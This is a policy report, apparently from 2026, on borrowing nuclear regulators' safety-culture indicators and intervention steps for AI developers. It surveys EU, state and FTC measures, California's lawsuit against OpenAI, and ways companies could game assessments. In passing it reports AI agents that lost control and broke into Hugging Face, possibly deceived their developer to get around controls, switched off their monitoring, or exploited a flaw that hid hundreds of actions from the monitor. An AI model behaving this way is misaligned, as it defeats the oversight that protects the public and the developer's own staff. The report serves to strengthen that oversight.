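- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
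- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

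The Code's examples are the nearest thing AI regulation has to the nuclear lists, and several have direct counterparts there. The most important omission is how a company responds to outside reviewers. A company could satisfy every example while rejecting whatever reviewers told it, even though Murley and the IAEA both treated resistance to outside views as a sign of decline. The Code covers outside evaluation elsewhere, but not as evidence about culture.

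The examples are also optional, and the company holds most of the evidence. METR (2025) built a template safety framework around the Code, with a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. The template reminds a company to address risk culture, but the section is easy to fill in. The AI Office would learn more by asking for the survey results and a sample of internal reports, with the date and outcome of each.

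Another commitment is closer to intervention criteria. Signatories must specify when they would consider a systemic risk acceptable, and use those criteria to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using a model. But the company writes the criteria and makes the decision, whereas for nuclear plants the regulator draws up the action matrix and decides which column each plant belongs in.

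### State laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

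Under SB 53, a company that promised in its framework to answer every outside finding within 30 days could face a penalty for leaving one unanswered, but a company that made no such promise could not. Enforcement makes existing promises more valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, so it is a poor substitute for requiring companies to make these promises. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that SB 53 prompted the change.

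The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents may have done this, but a company could plausibly argue that they did not. A nuclear regulator would want to hear about the incident either way, because the best time to learn from failures is before one causes harm.

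New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The legislature originally passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban might have given a court grounds to block a release, but the governor and legislature agreed to remove it.

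Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but only from 2028. Audits should at least produce dated findings that an official can follow up. Their effect on a reluctant company will depend on whether it has to respond to the findings and whether anyone later checks the corrections. NASA's record suggests that requiring an organization to receive advice is much less effective than requiring it to act on that advice.

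California legislators have also tried to influence who audits AI. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. Those versions might have improved audits, but neither would have let an official halt a developer's work for disregarding an audit.

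### Protection for employees who report dangers

Employees often know about a problem before regulators do. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

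This protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to METR or other private assessors. An OpenAI engineer who told METR about a disabled monitor would therefore have less protection under SB 53 than one who told the state, although METR might understand the problem sooner. This gap matters after the dismissals at OpenAI in October, whatever the true reasons for them. A law that relies on outside assessors should protect employees who speak to them honestly, while limiting disclosure of trade secrets unrelated to the danger.

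The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) leaves the directive's legal obligations in place alongside its own measure on risk culture. The directive helps employees in Europe most. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but might find it hard to use European law to get a job back. New York's general labour law also protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

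### The White House Accord and the Federal Trade Commission

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. Trump called the promise "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. According to ITPro, OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its four outside assessors, so the Accord may have had some effect. A company can still choose a narrow audit or disregard the results.

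The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has real powers but no rules specific to AI safety. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law, and it is weak evidence about any company's safety culture.

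The FTC can act against a company that misleads people about its safety practices. It can also act against a practice likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, if the benefits do not outweigh the harm. Its settlements over data security have often required companies to pay for an outside assessment every two years, for as long as twenty years. Under a similar order, disregarding an assessor's findings could be a breach in itself, and the AI developer could face penalties for it. But the FTC would first have to build a case or persuade the company to settle.

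### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, served it with a subpoena on 30 September, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group, on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first brought by a state over the attacks by AI agents.

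California is suing OpenAI under two old laws that are not specific to AI. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, invokes the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers nuisances that affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues under the first law that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs the social value, which is its public nuisance claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

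California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

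The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court had ruled on them when it filed its case. Some have good support in OpenAI's own account. Its staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The state's description of the discovery is less complete. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its staff had already found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, which makes its monitoring look somewhat better, though still too slow.

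OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK rightly warns that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Loss of control" could include anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a break-in, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

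The fact that more than 50 incidents went undisclosed is more troubling than the total. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. If OpenAI already knew of most of the undisclosed incidents then, it needs to explain why it didn't disclose them. If it found them in October, or if they were trivial, the nondisclosure is much less troubling. A list showing when each incident happened, when OpenAI discovered it and how severe it was would show which is true.

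California says it has not received such a list. It accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this part of the complaint at length. The IAEA counted difficulty in obtaining information as a sign of decline, but companies facing a lawsuit usually disclose as little as they can on their lawyers' advice. A slow reply to a subpoena is therefore weaker evidence about safety culture than a slow reply to an invited reviewer.

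OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the new disclosure framework, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general and support practical standards for the whole industry.

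OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted break-ins too. However, Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Competitors' behaviour also doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. OpenAI's reply about its reports and repairs is better, because outsiders can check at least some of it.

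California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI would barely notice a penalty of that size. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading communication separately, as California courts did when they imposed penalties of $302 million on Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh products. The order to change practices probably matters more than the money, because it could govern how OpenAI tests its models.

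The lawsuit could also uncover better evidence about OpenAI's culture than any assessor has seen. California can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including about the decision to keep testing on 27 June. But a judge may keep sensitive documents secret, and the parties may settle before trial. The court could rule for California on misleading statements without deciding whether OpenAI's culture was to blame.

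Other lawsuits make similar charges. In June, Florida accused OpenAI of ignoring internal and external safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). As private plaintiffs under that law, the groups must also show that they lost money or property.

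California also had influence over OpenAI through the company's restructuring. Before allowing it in October 2025, Bonta secured concessions that included giving priority to safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, who negotiated alongside him, said that the board's safety and security committee could halt the release of a model. This is the clearest power to stop a release at any American developer, but the company's own directors hold it.

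### What a nuclear regulator has that AI regulators lack

Suppose an outside assessor tells a developer in January that its agents can switch off their monitoring. The developer announces a repair in March, but in June an agent switches off the monitoring again. At an American nuclear plant, inspectors would keep their own record of a comparable defect and check the repair themselves. A serious enough defect would count against the plant until they had checked it. A repeated failure could lead to broader inspections and, if the failures were serious enough, to an order to shut down.

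American officials might not learn of the AI developer's January finding. The developer might not have to report the June failure either, if it harmed nobody. A state attorney general who heard about it could investigate and sue, but would then have to persuade a judge. If the model was on the European market, the European Commission could evaluate it and order changes without going to court first, but would have no deadline for doing so.

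American AI regulation therefore has no operating licence that an official can suspend, no inspectors with a standing right to enter developers' premises, no rule that findings stay open until an outsider has checked the correction, and no thresholds that force officials to consider the next step. The EU has partial substitutes for the licence and the inspectors, but not for the other two.

AI regulators have good reasons not to copy the nuclear system whole. The NRC can set thresholds because it has decades of inspection findings from similar plants and an accepted way to estimate how much each defect matters. AI regulators have neither, so a rule such as "stop training after ten losses of control" would be close to arbitrary. It could also penalize the company that looks hardest for incidents. Under its process for weak safety culture, the NRC can take two and a half years to request an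 assessment, and by then an AI developer will have replaced its models several times.

A licence could also protect large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford the paperwork, and a shutdown in one country could give the lead to a less careful developer in another. A regulator with strong powers can still use poor judgement, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. The NRC has also proposed reducing oversight of reactors and radioactive materials. Bonta joined other states in opposing the proposals six days before he sued OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Confronts Trump Administration’s Continued Attempts to Prioritize Industry* (2026).

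But leaving everything to discretion also has drawbacks. The IAEA found that regulators without criteria tended to act late. Companies also benefit from knowing the rules in advance, and OpenAI would have had less reason to feel singled out if the same conditions had applied to its competitors. Small, early steps are useful too, because a state official dissatisfied with a developer's answers currently has few options between another letter and a lawsuit.

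AI regulators could most easily borrow the nuclear system's treatment of known problems. A regulator can see that a company has refused an inspection, left a serious finding unanswered for 60 days, or had the same failure again after announcing a repair, without calculating the probability of a catastrophe. Any of these could trigger a mandatory outside inspection, and a second failure could trigger a pause in the affected activity until someone independent had checked the correction. Setting the deadlines would still require judgement, and officials would need a way to dismiss trivial findings. But such rules would be much easier to defend than a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be.

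## Indicators that can be applied to AI developers now

Outsiders have no tested list of signs that an AI developer is paying less attention to safety. The ten indicators below were compiled for this report, and nobody has measured how well they predict accidents. Most are adapted from signs that Murley listed for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency in 1999, and the rest draw on the IAEA's guides and Britain's nine warning flags.

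| Indicator | Nuclear sign behind it | Evidence to collect | Who can see it | Innocent explanation | What would tell the two apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition of findings | Resistance to outside suggestions; unanswered external reviews | Dated list of findings and replies | Company, reviewers | The company replied privately or retired the model | The reviewers' account; a test of the current model |
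| Verified closure | Ineffective corrective actions | Results of independent retests | Company, whoever did the retest | The reviewers' contract ended | Whether the company invited a retest |
| Repeated findings | Problems that recur after correction | Findings from different years, matched by cause | Reviewers with access to earlier reports | Reviewers went back to old faults on purpose | Whether the first correction dealt with the cause |
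| Who finds problems first | Outside organisations regularly find problems first | Alert logs and outsiders' reports | Company, embedded assessors | The company invites many reviewers | How long the evidence sat in the company's own logs |
| Time to disclosure | Difficulty in obtaining information | Dates of first alert, recognition, notice and publication | Public, in part | A victim or the police asked for silence | Whether the company published once that reason ended |
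| Reviewers' access and freedom to publish | Isolation; security as an excuse | Contracts, refused requests, redactions | Reviewers; public, in part | Real secrets | Whether the company offers a secure alternative |
| Treatment of staff who dissent or work with outsiders | Managers who do not want bad news | Confidential interviews, dismissals, exit terms | Employees, board | Misconduct | How the company treated others who did the same thing |
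| Commitments loosened when they begin to bind | Deferred commitments; last-minute requests for exemption | Versions of each policy, set beside test results | Public, in part | The old rule was badly designed | Whether the change came before the result; what replaced the rule |
| Exceptions made to meet release dates | Decisions dominated by concern for production | Tests skipped or shortened, and who approved it | Company, board, embedded assessors | The test duplicated another | The result when someone runs the test later |
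| Exchange of safety information with other developers | No exchange of information with other plants | Joint tests, shared incident reports | Other developers; public, in part | Trade secrets or competition law | Whether the company shares what is left after removing secrets |

The ten indicators should not be added into a single score, because one cause, such as the departure of the engineers who repair safety faults, can worsen several of them at once.

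A reader using only public documents can track changes to a company's commitments fairly well, and can partly see disclosure times, reviewers' terms and exchanges with other developers. The other six indicators should stay marked "unknown", which should not be read as a bad result.

### What happens to each finding

An assessor should first ask the company for a list of findings from outside reviews. For each finding, the list should give the reviewer's wording, the date, how serious the reviewer thought the fault was, the company's reply, and the name of whoever has to correct the fault. The reviewers should keep a copy, because a company that holds the only list could reword a finding so that a small change seems to resolve it.

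An outside expert should read a sample of findings and replies, with the names removed, and judge whether each reply addresses the defect. Counting rejections is not very informative, since a company may have good reasons for them. The ONR wrote a healthy version of each warning flag as well as a worrying one. Sugden explains that in the healthy version of the flag on regulatory relations, companies bring up their own problems without prompting. A developer that adds faults it already knows about to a reviewer's list should get credit, even though the list gets longer.

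Verified closure should expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions behind them and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A successful retest in March would therefore stop counting when the company replaces the model in June. This will keep the rate of verified closure low at any developer that releases models often, so the trend matters more than the level. A low rate may also be nobody's fault. For example, the lack of a retest after METR and Redwood's summer pilot would count against OpenAI only if OpenAI declined to have them back.

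Assessors should group findings by cause when they check for repeats. The Straits Times reported that one flaw METR and Redwood found in that pilot could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. Suppose a developer blocks a flaw like this, and the next reviewers find another way to hide actions. The two findings would have different titles, but both flaws might exist because the monitor relies on records that the agents can edit. A developer that blocked each route separately would appear to have no repeat findings, even though it had never corrected the underlying fault.

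### Who finds problems, and when others hear about them

When an outsider finds a problem first, the assessor should check what the company's own logs contained at the time. If they contained nothing, the monitoring had a gap, which may be purely technical. If staff saw an alert and set it aside, as happened at OpenAI two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the explanation is more likely to involve habits and priorities. Sorting a year's incidents this way would be much more useful than counting who found each problem first.

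Time to disclosure depends on which date counts as the discovery. A company can date its discovery of an incident from the first alert or from when someone senior understood the alert, and in one of OpenAI's incidents these were eight days apart. An assessor should record both dates, and should treat notice to the victim separately from publication. Publishing a security hole before anyone has closed it can help attackers, so delaying publication by some weeks may be responsible. Keeping the news from the organisation whose servers the agents entered is much harder to justify.

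### Reviewers' terms and dissenting staff

Companies often answer questions about outside review by listing their reviewers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes. It also said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model and candidates for the final release. This answer is useful because anyone can check it with the named organisations, but it does not show what the testers asked for and did not get.

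The requests from outside reviewers that a developer refuses are better evidence of its safety culture than the ones it grants. OpenAI describes its independent laboratory work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. An assessor could compare that description with each contract and ask the teams which methods they had wanted to use. If the refusals mostly concern model designs, a need for secrecy is a plausible reason, but if they mostly concern staff, internal messages and past incidents, they suggest that the company is protecting its reputation.

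It also matters what outsiders are allowed to review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, including how a company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells this kind of work, but the dates support it. A developer could give outsiders generous access to every finished model and still exclude them from the period when it makes most of its safety decisions.

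The most useful way to assess how a company treats its staff is to compare employees who did the same thing. If a company dismisses a researcher for sharing too much with an outside assessor, an investigator should look for employees who shared as much with a customer or a journalist and kept their jobs. The investigator also needs the written policy, with its date. The personnel records and the policy are unlikely to become public, so this indicator depends on a board or an assessor with access to them.

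Appointing an official critic is weak evidence of openness. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which a team member played devil's advocate, which had limited effect when the others did not believe the dissent was real. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. An assessor can test for influence by asking for five decisions that changed because an employee objected. If a large company cannot name any, it has either hired people who never disagree or stopped listening to its staff.

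### Commitments, release dates and competitors

Silicon Valley Bank is an example of a company that loosened a safeguard when it began to restrict what the bank could do. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

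The bank may have believed the new assumptions, but the change is suspicious because it came after an unwelcome result and made that result go away. An assessor can look for the same order of events at an AI developer by comparing the dates of its policy changes and test results. Counting the changes that loosen rules and those that tighten them also helps. A company that is honestly correcting badly designed rules should find some that are too lenient, so a long series of revisions that only loosen them is a bad sign. One revision, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause, is too few for this test.

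Exceptions made to meet a release date leave less of a public record, because a skipped test produces no result to publish. Large internet companies have a useful model for controlling such exceptions. Site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, agree an "error budget" with managers in advance. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once that time is used up, launches of new features are delayed. Managers can usually override the rule, but *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that overrides are deliberately burdensome and require a written review afterwards.

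An AI developer could commit in advance not to release a model until every serious finding has been verified as resolved. The chief executive could override this rule by giving the board written reasons before the release and a review of the consequences three months later. Assessors would then have a dated list of exceptions. The comparison with error budgets is limited because those budgets allow a certain amount of failure, and even an occasional catastrophe is unacceptable.

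Developers can exchange safety information without revealing much. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can think of all the useful test scenarios. Joint tests are fairly good evidence that a company isn't isolated, but evidence that it learned from another company's accident would be better. For example, after one developer reports that its agents escaped through a software server, an assessor can ask the others when they checked their own servers and what they found.

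### Nuclear signs that do not transfer

Many signs on the 1999 lists concern equipment that AI developers do not have. Radiation exposure, effluent discharges and valve alignment errors have no useful equivalent. Other signs depend on regulation. Failure to stay within a licence does not apply to a company without one, and "minimal compliance" means little where there are few rules.

Some signs can be applied to AI developers but would be falsely reassuring. Murley worried about plants that hired no managers from outside and sent nobody to technical conferences. AI developers constantly recruit from one another, and their researchers publish and attend conferences because it helps their careers. Nearly all developers would pass both tests, and a company could do so without ever telling anyone about its accidents.

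Safety culture may also decline faster at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 1999 report held that a plant's performance rarely, if ever, drops sharply over a short period, and some regulators found it helpful to review their assessments yearly. But an AI developer can replace its main model and reorganise its safety staff within a few months. A year between reviews would be too long, and six months is probably better.

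### Why more reported incidents can mean better reporting

A count of incidents depends on how many happen and what share of them the company notices. In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents break their restrictions 100 times in the first year, and its monitors catch 20 per cent of these incidents, so the company reports 20. In the second year the agents break their restrictions 60 times, but better monitors catch 75 per cent, so the company reports 45. Reported incidents have more than doubled, although actual incidents have fallen by 40 per cent.

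Assessors can estimate how much a company misses by planting harmless imitations of misbehaviour and counting how many its monitors catch. If they plant 20 each year, and the company catches 4 in the first and 15 in the second, the estimates are:

Year one: 20 ÷ (4/20) = 100 incidents

Year two: 45 ÷ (15/20) = 60 incidents

With only 20 imitations the estimates will be rough, and a capable model may hide its real misbehaviour better than assessors can hide their imitations, but the method is still much better than simply accepting the reported number. Assessors should also divide incidents by the amount of work the agents did, since a company that runs ten times as many agents will usually have more incidents.

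The severity of reported incidents can also help distinguish better reporting from declining safety. When reporting improves, most of the additional reports should be of minor incidents, because staff usually notice the serious ones already. If reports of serious incidents rise as fast as reports of minor ones, and monitoring hasn't changed, the company is probably becoming less safe.

### Forty findings in each of two years

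Suppose outside reviewers give an AI developer 40 findings in each of two years. A "repeat" is a finding that reports a fault an earlier review had already found.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 40 | 40 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected with reasons | 6 | 6 |
| Unanswered | 4 | 4 |
| Declared fixed | 24 | 24 |
| Verified as fixed | 9 | 3 |
| Repeats | 5 | 10 |
| Declared closure, as a share of accepted findings | 80% | 80% |
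| Verified closure, as a share of accepted findings | 30% | 10% |
| Repeats, as a share of all findings | 12.5% | 25% |

From the first year to the second, the number of repairs the company declared without independent confirmation rose from 15 to 21, and the number of old faults that came back doubled. The company's announcements would not show this decline, because in both years it could truthfully say it had fixed four-fifths of the findings it accepted.

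Verified closure can fall because repairs fail or because nobody checks them, so a fall alone does not show that the company has become careless. Suppose the reviewers tested 12 repairs in the first year and 9 worked. If they tested 12 again in the second year and only 3 worked, the repairs have become much less reliable. But if they tested only 4 and 3 worked, the success rate is still 75 per cent, and the assessor should find out why there were fewer tests. The reviewers may have run out of money, or the company may have stopped letting them in.

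The rise in repeats could also be due to chance. If each of the 15 repeats had been equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would happen about 30 per cent of the time. Checking how the company responded to each of the 10 repeated findings in year one gives a much firmer answer than counting them. If 8 of them concern faults that the company declared fixed in year one, then at least a third of that year's 24 declared repairs did not work. If all 10 are the findings that the company rejected or left unanswered in year one, its repairs may be fine, and the assessor should re-examine its reasons for rejecting six of them and its failure to answer the other four.

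The table also weights every finding equally. Three verified repairs to dangerous faults matter more than nine corrections to badly labelled charts, so a real version would need separate rows for serious findings.

### The three intervention questions, adapted

Murley's three questions for deciding when to intervene at a nuclear plant, about events, corrections and culture, need some changes before anyone can ask them about an AI developer:

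1. For the same amount of AI activity and the same quality of monitoring, are serious incidents and repeated findings becoming less frequent?
2. Do the company's corrections still work when someone independent tests them on its current models?
3. Do employees and outside reviewers find it easier than they did six months ago to report a problem and get a decision about it?

The first question allows for growth and better reporting. The second requires a new test after each major change of model. The third replaces a general judgement about culture with a question that employees can answer in interviews, though those who are frightened may not answer honestly even in confidence.

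Murley would let a plant keep operating if the answers were mostly positive, but he did not say whether any question should count more than the others. For an AI developer, one reasonable rule would give the second question priority, because testing a repair requires less interpretation than an interview or an incident count. If serious repairs fail independent tests in two consecutive six-month reviews, the people overseeing the company should take stronger action even if its incident numbers look good. Untested repairs should count as failures if the company refused the test, and as missing information otherwise.

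In the 40-findings example, repeat findings doubled, so the answer to the first question is probably no, although chance or a more thorough review could also explain the increase. The answer to the second depends on how many repairs the reviewers tested. Nobody has evidence to answer the third. A nuclear regulator would send inspectors to find out, but at an AI developer someone else has to do this.

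### Who could act in a regulator's place

Five groups have some influence over AI developers, and each could follow a rough version of the steps that a nuclear regulator takes.

| Group | Closer watching | Pressing the executives | Forcing a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Read the full list of findings every quarter | Make executives explain each failed repair; commission an outside review | Halt a release or training run; replace managers |
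| Assessors | Retest repairs | Report unanswered findings to the board | Withdraw and say why |
| Insurers | Ask for results of retests before renewing a policy | Raise the price or narrow the cover | Refuse cover |
| Large customers | Require prompt notice of incidents | Ask for a repair plan with dates | Suspend use or change supplier |
| Employees | Record concerns in writing | Take them to the board, together if possible | Report to the authorities; refuse to take part; resign |

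Boards have the most power of the five but often lack information, because they learn about the company from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Brundage and colleagues recommend sharing complete, unredacted audit reports with boards, and assessors should deliver these directly to the directors. Independence is harder to arrange, because a director who owns shares in the company can lose money when a release is delayed, and a chief executive who sits on the safety committee helps judge their own decisions.

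Assessors have the best evidence, but nobody has to follow their recommendations, and they may have reasons to stay on good terms with the company. thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a company that has considered buying an assessor could reward a friendly one by buying it.

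Shared history between a reviewer and a developer is a milder problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes several earlier research projects Apollo did with OpenAI. This experience makes Apollo's staff better qualified to examine OpenAI's models, but it may also make them more reluctant to embarrass former colleagues. Disclosing the relationship, as Apollo does, lets readers judge for themselves.

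Insurers can ask difficult questions without anyone's permission, since a developer that wants cover has to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want companies that sell frontier AI to governments to have explicit cover for those risks. But an insurer has little financial reason to care about losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in an accident that costs $500 million as in one that costs $500 billion. Insurers also have few past accidents from which to calculate a price, and a rich developer can go without insurance.

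A large customer can write safety conditions into a contract, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments do so, with the strictest conditions in fields such as health and defence. A ministry could require a developer to report any serious incident within three days and to share the results of retests. But customers mostly care about the product they buy. A bank may never ask about an experimental model it cannot use, although experimental models caused much of the trouble in 2026. A customer that has built its systems around one supplier will also hesitate to switch.

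Employees see problems earliest and have the most to lose. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that leading AI experts are scarce enough to choose their employers, and that some do move when they think a company is not serious about safety. Losing them hurts the company, which gives their objections some weight. But when the most worried people leave, the remaining employees are less worried on average and may not object to the next problem. Employees who stay and write to the board as a group may achieve more than they would by resigning one at a time, provided the company does not dismiss them.

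An assessor with no power over the developer could report its evidence to a customer that has such power but would not otherwise see the evidence, if the developer's contracts with both allowed it. A large customer could insist on these terms when it signs. No law prevents this today, and failed repairs would then have consequences that the developer's executives could not easily overlook.

### How a company could game the indicators

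A developer that knows how outsiders judge it will be tempted to improve its figures in the easiest way. It could steer reviewers towards easy subjects, such as the wording of its documents, and then correct 35 of 40 trivial findings within a month. Assessors can guard against this by rating each finding's seriousness before the company replies and reporting serious findings separately. They also need to choose their own questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of just confirming the company's preferred approach.

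Choosing friendly reviewers is harder to detect, because a mild report may be accurate. A company could publish the names of assessors who applied and its reasons for rejecting any of them. It could also offer every assessor the same minimum terms, which would let outsiders see whether the toughest one got the least access. Mother Jones objected in November that OpenAI's terms gave each of its four assessors very different amounts of time and access. Some variation makes sense when the tasks differ, but it makes the results hard to compare.

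Repeating the same review at several companies is another protection. METR designed its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* as a periodic assessment of whole companies, not tied to model releases. The four participants approved which confidential details METR could publish, so the format is still open to pressure. But a company that took part in the first round and dropped out of the second would have to explain why.

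Paperwork can hide faults, and *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none. A developer could answer every finding with forty pages, mark it closed, and rely on nobody having time to read them. It could also split one serious fault into ten small ones, correct nine, and report 90 per cent closure.

Random retests are the best defence against closure on paper, and they don't have to be expensive. Suppose a company has declared 24 findings fixed, and 6 of the repairs do not work. An assessor who picks 6 of the 24 at random and tests them has about an 86 per cent chance of catching at least one failure:

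1 − (18/24 × 17/23 × 16/22 × 15/21 × 14/20 × 13/19) ≈ 0.86

The assessor has to select the six after the company has declared the repairs complete. If the company chooses them, or learns in advance which ones the assessor will test, it only has to make sure those six work.
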